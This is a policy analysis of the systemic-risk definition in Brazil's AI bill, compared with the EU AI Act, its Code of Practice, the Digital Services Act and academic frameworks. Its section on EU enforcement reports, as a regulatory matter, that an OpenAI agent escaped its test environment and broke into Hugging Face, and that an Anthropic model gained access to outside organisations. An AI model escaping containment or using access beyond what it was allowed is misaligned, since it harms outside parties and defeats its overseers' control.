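# Defining systemic risk from general-purpose generative AI: reach, cascading failures, rare harms and exacerbating factors

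## What Brazil's AI bill says and what it leaves undefined

Systemic risk, in the regulation of artificial intelligence, is the possibility of harm to a whole society, sector or set of rights, rather than isolated harm to individuals. Regulators took the term from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others that have lent to it. In AI they use it mostly for general-purpose AI, meaning models or systems that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known of these, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are also generative: they produce or substantially change text, images, audio, video or code. The same model can answer a patient's question and write a bank's software, so a defect in it can affect both.

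Brazil's Congress has been working on a general AI law, Bill 2338/2023 (*Projeto de Lei*, or PL, 2338/2023), since May 2023. The bill sorts AI by risk, banning a few uses, including autonomous weapons, and placing extra duties on a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring, medical diagnosis and the granting of public benefits. A separate group of articles covers general-purpose and generative systems, and the longest list of duties in that group applies only to systems "with systemic risk". The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on it. If the bill becomes law, the company that builds a system will have to use a one-sentence definition to decide whether the system carries systemic risk. A regulator may disagree, and a judge may have to settle the matter using the same definition.

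### The definition

That sentence is item XXX of Article 4. It defines systemic risk (*risco sistêmico*) as potential adverse negative effects (*efeitos adversos negativos*) arising from a general-purpose and generative AI system (*de propósito geral e generativa*) with a significant impact (*impacto significativo*) on individual and social fundamental rights (*direitos fundamentais individuais e sociais*). Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's version of a text), used this wording in *Complementação de Voto* shortly before the Senate vote. The approved text contains the same sentence, and the law firm Campos Thomaz has put a machine translation of that text online.

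Two other items of Article 4 define general-purpose and generative AI. A general-purpose system (item III) is based on a model trained on large-scale databases. It can perform a wide variety of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for, and other companies can integrate it into their own products. Generative AI (item IV) is a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Neither item sets a numerical threshold, even for "large-scale".

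Fundamental rights in Brazil are mainly those in Title II of the 1988 Constitution. Article 5 covers individual and collective rights, including life, liberty, equality, property, privacy, free expression, due process and, since a 2022 amendment, the protection of personal data. Article 6 covers social rights, which usually oblige the state to provide something rather than to refrain from interfering. They include education, health, food, work, housing and social security. A chatbot's mistake about a sickness benefit bears on the right to social security, and a mistake about a drug dose bears on the right to health. Because the two articles cover most areas of life, the definition's reference to rights excludes very little, and any substantial limit on its scope has to come from the rest of its wording.

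Item XXX, however, omits collective and political rights, which Title II also covers. Article 3 of the bill, which lists its principles, is broader and names individual, social, collective and economic rights. A lawyer could use this difference to argue that the definition excludes interference with elections. The argument is weak, because most such interference affects free expression and access to information, which are individual rights, but adding "collective" and "political" to item XXX would rule it out.

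### Reading the sentence phrase by phrase

The word "potential" in item XXX covers harm that has not yet happened, but the item does not say how likely that harm must be. For high-risk systems, Articles 14 and 15 require regulators to weigh the probability and severity of adverse impacts, and one of the criteria in Article 15 takes account of mitigation measures already in place. Item XXX has no comparable provisions. Read literally, it covers any effect if someone can describe how it might happen. It also leaves unclear whether a developer that has blocked a dangerous kind of output should assess the system with or without the block.

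One of the adjectives in "adverse negative" is redundant. Lawyers presume that every word in a statute has a purpose, so someone may try to give each adjective a separate meaning. A drafter could delete one of them.

The phrase "general-purpose and generative" matters more. If a system must be both, the definition excludes a tool that only clones voices, which is generative but not general-purpose, and a general-purpose model that only classifies and scores. The grammar supports this narrow reading, since the sentence refers to one system, in the singular, and joins the two descriptions with "and" (*e*). The bill's record supports a broader reading, in which either description is enough. Gomes noted that he had accepted Amendment 14, by Senator Alessandro Vieira, to extend the duties of Article 30 from general-purpose systems to generative ones as well, which would make little sense if every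 system covered already had to be general-purpose. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, civil society and academia, also wrote "generative or general-purpose" when it summarised these rules in a 2026 technical note. Article 31 gives only weak support to either reading. In the committee's wording, it covers only developers of generative systems, which shows that senators could separate the two groups, but also that they had wording for this and did not use it in item XXX.

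The wider reading has better support, but a company that preferred the narrow one could point to the literal wording. Changing "and" to "or" would remove the ambiguity.

The bill gives no way to measure "significant impact". It also uses "significantly" without defining it in Article 15, for systems that significantly affect people in a vulnerable group, and in Article 23, for public decisions that significantly affect a person's interests. Senators did define a related term, "relevant legal effects", as negative consequences in law that alter, block or extinguish fundamental rights and freedoms. An official would have to choose a measure of significance, and different measures can lead to different conclusions. Suppose one system gives wrong advice about sickness benefit to one in a thousand of its ten million users, and another contributes to one death. The first misleads 10,000 people,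 most of whom lose some money and an afternoon. It has the greater impact if the official counts the people affected, but the second does if the official considers gravity or whether anyone can undo the harm. Item XXX gives no basis for choosing between these measures.

The phrase is also grammatically ambiguous, because "with a significant impact" can describe either the effects or the system. If it describes the system, then any adverse effect of an influential system counts, however slight. That reading is probably unintended, and a plural verb in the Portuguese (*que tenham*, "that have") would tie the impact to the effects.

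The phrase "arising from" does not settle which causes count when a harm has more than one. For example, when a fraudster uses a model to imitate a relative's voice, the harm arises from both the fraudster's decision and the model's ability.

More importantly, nothing in item XXX makes the risk systemic in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition does not include scale (how many people are affected), spread (whether a fault travels from one place to another) or capability (what the model can do, which is the starting point of the European Union's AI Act). A chatbot that discloses one patient's diagnosis has a significant impact on an individual fundamental right, privacy, so the possibility of that disclosure is a systemic risk under a literal reading of item XXX. Every general-purpose system that handles personal information could cause a similar harm, so on this reading the definition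 covers nearly all of them.

### How the term got into the bill

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco's original bill did not define systemic risk. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English copy, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Article 4 contains eight definitions, none of which concerns systemic risk, general-purpose AI or generative AI. The term appears only in item XI of Article 3, which includes the prevention, precaution and mitigation of systemic risks among the bill's principles. In the Portuguese text, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), these *riscos sistêmicos* derive "from intentional or unintentional uses" and from the unforeseen effects of AI systems.

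The Senate's revision removed "systemic" from the same principle, which now covers "risks and damages" in general. The new item XXX limits systemic risk to general-purpose and generative AI. The revision also dropped the reference to intentional and unintentional uses, which would have answered the question about the fraudster.

The Senate text also dropped a measure of scale. Article 18 of the 2023 text set out criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. The leading criterion was large-scale implementation, which the regulator would judge by how many people the system affected, over how wide an area, for how long and how often. This criterion never applied to systemic risk as such, but it shows that a Brazilian drafter had already found a workable way to describe reach. The corresponding article in the Senate text, Article 15, mentions only the "extent and probability" of a system's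 risks.

Gomes drafted several versions between June and December 2024, and senators filed close to two hundred amendments. Four of those, numbers 163, 164, 184 and 198, would have limited the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to systems in the high-risk category. Gomes rejected them on the ground that the text already made clear that the measures apply to systems with systemic risk. He was relying on the label to do the narrowing that the amendments' sponsors wanted. A label that takes in nearly every general-purpose system cannot do it, and this is the best reason, from within the bill's own history, for making item XXX more exact. (His answer also overstated the role of the label, since several of the duties apply without it.)

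### What the label triggers

The table lists the articles that are relevant to general-purpose and generative systems. The "developer" is the company or person that builds the system, and the "deployer" (*aplicador* in Portuguese) is the one that uses it in a service or decision. In the row for Article 32, an API is the connection through which one company's software uses another's.

| Article | Who must act | When | Duty | Only if the risk is systemic? |
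|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Developer of a general-purpose and generative system | Before release | Assess the expected levels of risk, including potential systemic risk | No: this assessment decides the label |
| 30 | The same developer | Before commercial release | Meet seven requirements on testing, documents, data and energy | Yes |
| 31 (committee wording) | Developer of a generative system | Before commercial release | Adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks | No |
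| 32 | Developer that offers its system to other companies, for example through an API | For as long as the service runs | Cooperate with those companies on mitigating risks and respecting rights | No |
| 42 | Any developer, distributor or deployer | After a serious incident | Report it to the authority for the sector | No |

Article 30 is thus the only one that depends on the label. Under it the developer must:

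- describe the general-purpose model;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as is appropriate and technically feasible;
- document the risks that remain and that it cannot mitigate;
- use only data that someone collected and processed lawfully, under adequate governance;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system to reduce its use of energy and resources and its waste;
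- write technical documentation and instructions that other developers, distributors and deployers can understand.

These duties apply only to developers, whether they supply the model by itself, inside another product or under a free and open-source licence. A bank or hospital that deploys a labelled system has no duties under Article 30 unless it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose, in which case it becomes a developer under Article 18.

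The requirements are modest. Five of the seven are duties to document or publish something. None of the seven obliges the developer to bring systemic risk below a given level, monitor it after release, or withhold a system that has too much of it. The explicit duty to mitigate is in Article 31, which also covers generative systems with no systemic risk. A broad definition of systemic risk would therefore burden developers less than they may fear. A narrow one would mainly deprive regulators and deployers of documents, though they would badly want the record of tests and the list of unmitigated risks after an accident.

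The developer applies the label to itself, through the preliminary assessment in Article 29. This assessment is compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems, but Article 12 makes it optional for AI in general, which CGI.br calls a contradiction in a law built on risk. The developer must consider the uses it can reasonably expect and the criteria in the bill's section on high risk. Those ten criteria, listed in Article 15, are the closest the bill comes to a measure of systemic risk. They include harm to vulnerable groups, the reversibility of damage, a history of damage, and the extent and probability of the risks.

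The ten criteria have two defects as a test for systemic risk. First, senators wrote them for deciding which new uses to list as high-risk, and a single criterion is enough for that. Second, one of them is a "high potential for systemic damage", with cybersecurity as an example, so a developer would already need to know whether a risk is systemic to apply it. The committee's version had an eleventh criterion, on risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Gomes defended it against an amendment, but it is absent from the text the Senate approved.

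Article 12 may let a regulator overrule a developer that finds no systemic risk in its own product. It allows the competent authority to reclassify a system after notice and a hearing. That authority would be the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD), which coordinates the sector regulators under the bill. But Article 12 belongs to the chapter on excessive and high risk, so a developer could dispute that it extends to the systemic label. The ANPD clearly can loosen requirements, since Article 33 lets it define cases in which the duties on general-purpose and generative AI become simpler or no longer apply.

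Timing is the harder problem, because the developer makes its assessment before release, when the system has few or no users and no record of harm in ordinary use. Article 26 requires the impact assessment for a high-risk system to continue throughout the system's life, with periodic updates, but the articles on general-purpose and generative AI contain no such duty. Under those articles, a developer could correctly find no systemic risk in a model with five thousand testers, gain fifty million users within the year, and never have to reassess it. Article 25 requires companies to report unexpected and relevant risks to people's rights that they discover after release, but it is among the rules on high-risk assessments, and it only works if the company notices the risk.

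Article 42 requires companies to report serious incidents, meaning events that endanger life, interrupt critical infrastructure or gravely violate fundamental rights, regardless of how the system is classified. This duty begins only once the sector's authority has set the reporting deadline and the criteria for severity.

### Batista's three definitions

In July 2025 André Filipe Batista, a professor at Insper, a university in São Paulo, put a set of amendments to the Chamber committee that is examining the bill. Batista (2025), in *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, left item XXX as it stands and proposed three new definitions to go with it:

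- An *adverse effect* is an unwanted, unintentional or unexpected consequence of an AI system's use or operation that can harm rights or legitimate interests, even when people use the system as instructed.
- A *limitation or contraindication of use* is a situation, context or type of use for which the system is unsuitable, or which its maker advises against, because of its risks or technical limits.
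- An *adverse event* is a failure, unexpected behaviour or other occurrence in the system's operation that reveals a risk or produces an adverse effect, even if no damage or security incident follows at once.

Batista's proposal borrows both terms and procedures from the regulation of medicines. He would add to Article 18 a duty to supply a plain-language document, very similar to the leaflet in a box of tablets, giving the system's purpose, recommended conditions of use, contraindications, known adverse effects and a contact for reporting incidents. The developer would write it, and the deployer would update it after any adaptation that changes how the system works. A change to Article 26 would require monitoring for adverse effects, limitations and incidents, in proportion to the system. Batista argues that if Congress leaves these duties out of the statute, each authority may invent different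 requirements. He also argues that monitoring spares companies lawsuits and emergency measures later.

The definition of adverse event is the most useful. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices before giving it. The patient is unharmed and Article 42 probably does not apply, but under Batista's scheme this is an adverse event and can be counted. A regulator who counts such near misses learns about a fault earlier than one who waits for injuries. The definition of adverse effect is also useful, because it blocks the defence that the maker is not responsible if the user followed the instructions. It would also define a term that item XXX already uses.

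Even with all three definitions in force, a judge would not know how many adverse effects, or how serious, amount to a significant impact, and the definitions do not distinguish a systemic effect from an individual one. Articles 18 and 26 concern high-risk systems, so the leaflet and monitoring requirements would not apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless one of its uses is on the high-risk list. Batista's text would require companies to monitor, but not to send any authority a count of adverse events.

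The comparison with medicine fails in one respect. A regulator approves a medicine for named conditions, called indications, and the contraindications are exceptions to that approval. A general-purpose system has no indications. People use it for purposes its developer never considered, and a list of unsuitable uses would be either endless or too vague to guide anyone. Contraindications make more sense for the products that deployers build on a general model, each with its own purpose, than for the model itself.

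### Where the bill stands in December 2026

After the Senate vote, the bill went to a special committee of the Chamber, with the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. A companion bill from the federal government, PL 6.237/2025, gives the ANPD its powers over AI. According to CGI.br, the government introduced it to fix a possible constitutional defect in the main bill, where the proposal for those powers came from the wrong branch of government.

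The Chamber was due to vote on the bill in June 2026. On 9 June, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had postponed the vote because the text was still being prepared and its progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. The unfinished text was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. The talks matter because the bill began in the Senate, which must vote on any amendments the Chamber makes. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote had been moved to after the October elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026).

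By early December there was no sign of a vote or a published text from Ribeiro, so the Senate's item XXX remains the current wording. Nobody outside the negotiations can know whether the Chamber will change it. CGI.br has asked the Chamber to leave adequate time between publishing Ribeiro's text and holding the final vote. That interval would be the last good opportunity to correct a definition in public.

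A Brazilian bill on competition in digital markets has also used the word "systemic", which may cause confusion. While deputies were still negotiating the bill in November, it contained new obligations for companies of "systemic relevance" (*relevância sistêmica*) and wider powers for Cade, the competition authority, according to *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana* (Vilanova, 2026). *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Chamber had passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The word describes a company's position in a market in that bill and a risk to rights in the AI bill, so a firm could meet one description without meeting the other.

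### Four criteria that could fill the gap

Congress could refine item XXX, or the ANPD could interpret it, using four criteria that keep the link to fundamental rights and help define "significant" and "systemic". No published amendment appears to contain all four.

- Reach is the number of people who receive the same output, or meet the same tendency, of one model over a stated period.
- Cascade is the process by which a failure in one place causes failures elsewhere, which cause more in their turn.
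- Rare and unreported harm is damage too infrequent for tests before release to reveal, or that never enters any register because nobody recognises or reports it.
- Exacerbating factors are foreseeable conditions in the surroundings or the users, such as a power cut or an election, that make a harm likelier or worse.

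## Choosing what makes a risk systemic: capability, effect or spread

Before writing any of the four criteria into a legal text, the drafter has to decide what makes a risk systemic. A definition can be based on capability (what a model can do), effect (what harm it causes) or spread (how harm travels from where it began). In EU law, the AI Act starts from capability, the Digital Services Act from effect, and financial regulation from spread. Brazil's item XXX starts from effect, since it mentions only harm to rights.

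Whether the law defines systemic risk by capability, effect or spread determines which companies it covers and what evidence a regulator needs. A laboratory can test a model's capabilities before anyone uses it, but evidence of effects and spread mostly comes later, from the people and organisations that depend on the model.

### Capability: Articles 3 and 51 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides developers of general-purpose models into two tiers. All of them must meet rules on transparency and copyright. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also, under Article 55, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under point 65 of the definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

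- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole.
- It can propagate at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products on the model and their customers.

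Most of the narrowing comes from the condition on capabilities. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act does not explain when a risk is "specific" to them. Two law professors and a philosopher, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings:

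- Only the most advanced models create this kind of risk. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The most advanced models create a markedly higher level of the risk. If an older model gives a would-be poisoner a little help and the newest gives a great deal, the risk is systemic.
- The risk comes from abilities that advanced models have, even if lesser models share them. Writing text is one such ability, so this reading takes in false statements and discrimination.

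Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broad reading based on shared abilities, but they conclude that the reading based on a higher level of risk is the current law. Under guidelines from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. The odd result is that a risk, however grave, is not systemic if old and new models carry it equally.

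The reference to the EU market probably reflects the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. Read strictly, it could cover only economic harm. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes the market possible, so harm to those rights should count, though they concede that the wording does not settle this. Brazil's Congress has no reason to copy this condition.

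The Brazilian text could also usefully copy the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its rule that future effects must be reasonably foreseeable. Together they would exclude the far-fetched harms that item XXX covers because of the word "potential". Neither text defines "significant".

The condition on propagation resembles a test of spread, but it covers a simpler process than a cascade. Every product built on a defective model can inherit the defect at once, without one product's failure causing the next.

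Article 51 of the Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 51*, sets out two ways a model can qualify as having systemic risk. Technical tests can show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size of the training data and the number of registered end users, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

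The testing route is much easier to apply because the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can change this number as technology develops.

Articles 3 and 51 are poorly matched. As worded, Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, whereas Article 3 also requires significant impact and propagation. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must satisfy both articles, because otherwise a very advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would count as systemically risky. Item XXX also leaves unclear whether to assess a system with or without its safeguards.

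### What the compute threshold catches and misses

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold, while training one with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

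The developer can calculate this number from its own records before release, without predicting who will use the model, so the threshold avoids the timing problem in the Brazilian bill. It also selects companies that can afford very large training runs. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines set a much lower threshold for a model to count as general-purpose at all, requiring 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language.

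But training compute doesn't measure where a model is used or by how many people. If every public clinic in Brazil used the 70-billion-parameter model to sort patients by urgency, the model would still be below the threshold, while a larger model used by a few hundred researchers would be above it. Hacker and colleagues make the same criticism and give real examples of harm from less advanced technology, including image generators that make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission could in principle designate a smaller model by its own decision, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

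The number and the definition also diverge over time. The number stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so more models pass it each year as computing gets cheaper. The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the capability needed to meet it rises with every new release. A model that met the definition two years ago may no longer meet it, even if the same hospitals and banks still use it and it poses the same danger to their patients and customers. Better training methods are a further problem because they let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations.

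### How the Code of Practice turns the definition into a procedure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, tells developers how to carry out their duties. It is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it benefits from a presumption that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Under its chapter on safety and security, the developer works through four steps:

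1. It takes four risks as systemic from the start: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It looks for other risks in five areas, which are the ones Article 3 lists: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
3. It compares each candidate with a list of features in Appendix 1 of the Code to decide whether it is systemic.
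4. It analyses each systemic risk, judges whether the level is acceptable and applies safeguards.

Three of the features are essential and repeat the conditions in Article 3. The appendix adds six contributing features, which Hacker and colleagues list. Plain-language explanations are in brackets.

- Dependence on capability (the risk grows as models become more capable).
- Dependence on reach (it grows as more people use the model).
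- High velocity (it can materialise faster than anyone can respond).
- Compounding effects (it can set off further risks, as in a cascade).
- Difficulty of reversal.
- Asymmetric impact (a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm).

A Brazilian drafter could borrow much of this list. It includes both reach and cascading, and it adds speed and reversibility, which help decide whether an impact is significant. It omits harm that tests miss or nobody reports, and surrounding conditions that make harm worse. It also gives no measurements, so developers have to judge for themselves how fast counts as high velocity.

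The Code's treatment of rights is a greater problem for Brazil. Developers must look for risks in five areas, including fundamental rights, and the appendix mentions discrimination and false output as tendencies to consider. But none of the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic is a rights category, and only harmful manipulation comes close. Hacker and colleagues attribute this to a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to harms that people already suffer. They doubt that developers will do much about risks outside those four. Since item XXX concerns only fundamental rights, copying the list of four into Brazilian law would leave out most of what the definition is meant to protect.

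### Effect: the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, never defines systemic risk. Article 34 instead requires the largest platforms and search engines, which the law identifies by their number of users, to assess four categories of it:

- the dissemination of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, whether actual or foreseeable;
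- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

A list like this is easy to start using. A company that has to assess effects on non-discrimination or children's rights does not first have to prove that its technology is the most advanced or that the harm affects a market. The list is also open-ended, so regulators can include harms that legislators did not foresee.

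An open list makes it unclear where systemic risk begins. According to Hacker and colleagues, earlier critics objected that such a list leaves the term's meaning to political pressure and to negotiation between regulators and platforms. Some asked which system the word "systemic" refers to, since it could be the whole platform, its recommendation software or the wider digital environment. The DSA's recitals give a partial answer by emphasising rapid and wide spread. A regulator still has to decide when many individual violations of a right become a systemic risk, which item XXX leaves open.

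The Grok case shows what the effect approach can do. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material made with Grok appeared on the network, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Making such images does not take a frontier model, and the Commission did not need to show that it did. But the Commission could use the DSA only because Grok was part of a very large platform, and Article 34 would not have covered the same images from a small website.

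### Spread: the definition from finance

Economists developed the idea of systemic risk by studying bank runs. Hacker and colleagues collect several definitions from this literature. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott describe the risk of breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its parts. Steven Schwarcz describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Since 2010, when the EU set up a board to monitor such risks, EU law has similarly defined systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

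These definitions distinguish systemic harm from harm that is merely large. A bank that cheats a million customers causes great harm, but it causes a systemic crisis only if other institutions fail or the financial system stops doing its job. Applied to AI, the finance approach would exclude a chatbot's disclosure of one patient's diagnosis, which item XXX includes.

It would also exclude too much. If a chatbot gives ten million people the same wrong advice about sickness benefit, each may lose money independently, without a chain of failures or the collapse of the social security agency. Most people would still want a law on systemic risk to cover this harm. Finance also has a clear system to protect, whereas a law on fundamental rights would have to name one, such as the health service, the courts or the electoral process.

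### A framework that combines effect and spread

Hacker and colleagues try to keep the strengths of both approaches. They draw on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to identify four dimensions of systemic risk: the scale and scope of harm; collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses; harm that may be irreversible; and complexity, meaning connections that let harm spread in ways nobody can fully predict. They also distinguish four levels at which such risk can arise.

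- *Single model.* Many organisations depend on one model or platform, so its bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation alike.
- *Multiple models.* Several models fail together because their developers used similar data or designs. Trading systems that all sell at the same moment are an example.
- *Model and platform.* A platform amplifies what a model produces, as X did with Grok's images.
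- *Model and institution.* A public body or bank builds a model into its decisions. A policing model trained on biased arrest records, for instance, can send more patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

The levels help an investigator decide where to look. A developer testing its own model can find the bias at the single-model level, but it cannot see that a rival's model has the same fault, and it may not know which public bodies use its product.

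The paper tests the DSA, the AI Act and its own framework on three harms. "Hallucination" here means output that is false or misleading.

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Framework of Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Systemic: Article 34 refers to the right to non-discrimination | Systemic on balance, though evidence that bias grows with model size is mixed | Systemic when it affects a substantial part of a protected group |
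| Hallucination | Systemic if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful, because error rates fall as models advance | Systemic when it damages shared information at scale, but not when errors are isolated |
| Environmental damage | Arguable through health and other rights, but not a category of its own | Systemic, because advanced models use disproportionate energy | Systemic |

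Hallucination is the best evidence that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is too narrow. The paper cites a 2024 study that found false output in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now obsolete, but the more advanced one made fewer errors, so the risk is hard to call specific to advanced capabilities. Total harm can still rise. If the error rate halves while the number of answers grows tenfold, people receive five times as many false answers. Counting the people affected would reveal this increase, while comparing risk levels between models would miss it.

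The discrimination result is less well supported. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that research on model size and bias has produced mixed results, and they rely partly on people using the most advanced models more widely and trusting them more. This argument is about reach and would apply equally to an older model with as many users.

They add up the energy and water use of AI as a whole to show that the environmental damage is large. But Item XXX, like Article 30 of the Brazilian bill, concerns the risk from one system. Few systems would have a significant impact on anyone's rights through their energy use alone, even if the industry's total did. The duty in Article 30 to reduce energy use and waste deals with the problem more directly.

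The framework also lacks a rule for borderline cases. It does not establish whether a risk must have all four dimensions or how much of each is enough, and it classifies all three main examples as systemic. The clearest negative example is the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. The paper treats this as serious individual harm that may not be systemic if such cases remain exceptional. A judge would need to know how many similar cases would make the harm systemic.

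Hacker and colleagues recommend that the EU drop the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the market. They also want regulators to assess a model together with the platform that distributes it. Their case for dropping the two conditions is strong, because neither follows from the idea of systemic risk. Brazil would not need to make either change, because item XXX contains neither condition.

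### Reasons to keep a narrow test

A narrow capability test still has advantages. A company can compare one number with its training records and know whether it has to comply, without a legal argument about effects on society as a whole. Few companies train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, so small firms avoid the cost of complying and the regulator can concentrate on a short list of models. Hacker and colleagues accept these reasons but object that the AI Act mixes the question of which risks are systemic with the question of which developers should have extra duties. They would answer the two separately, by defining systemic risk broadly and stating openly that the duties cover only models above a certain size or capability, or released after a certain date.

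This separation would suit the Brazilian bill. A threshold in Article 30 could limit the number of companies with duties better than the definition does, and without implying that other models are harmless. The ANPD could also achieve this by using its power under Article 33 to simplify or remove duties.

The EU test also provides less legal certainty than it appears to. Its numerical threshold determines who must comply, but developers still identify the risks outside the Code's list of four, choose most of the tests and propose what level of risk is acceptable. In November 2026, three civil society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders about this. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their complaint that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations.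 They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. Brazil's Article 29 would rely even more on self-assessment, since the developer would decide, with no numerical threshold, whether its system carries systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

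The systemic-risk label had practical consequences from the start. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered protection against theft of the models, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

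During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent (a model that can act on computers by itself) escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes unnamed people interviewed by Bloomberg, who said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. The Commission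 confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These incidents involved hacking and loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code treats as systemic from the start, so a capability test should cover them. The legal difficulty is that they happened during testing. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers what happens during testing. But Bloomberg's sources believe that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Item XXX does not address testing either. A Brazilian drafter should settle whether a system can create systemic risk before its release, because both sets of victims were outside the companies that ran the tests.

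Capability tests also require skilled staff. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If Brazil adopted a similar test, the ANPD would need its own evaluators or access to another country's results.

### Brazil among twenty jurisdictions

Most countries that regulate general-purpose AI have no leading developer within their borders. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, provision by provision as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in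 at least three areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

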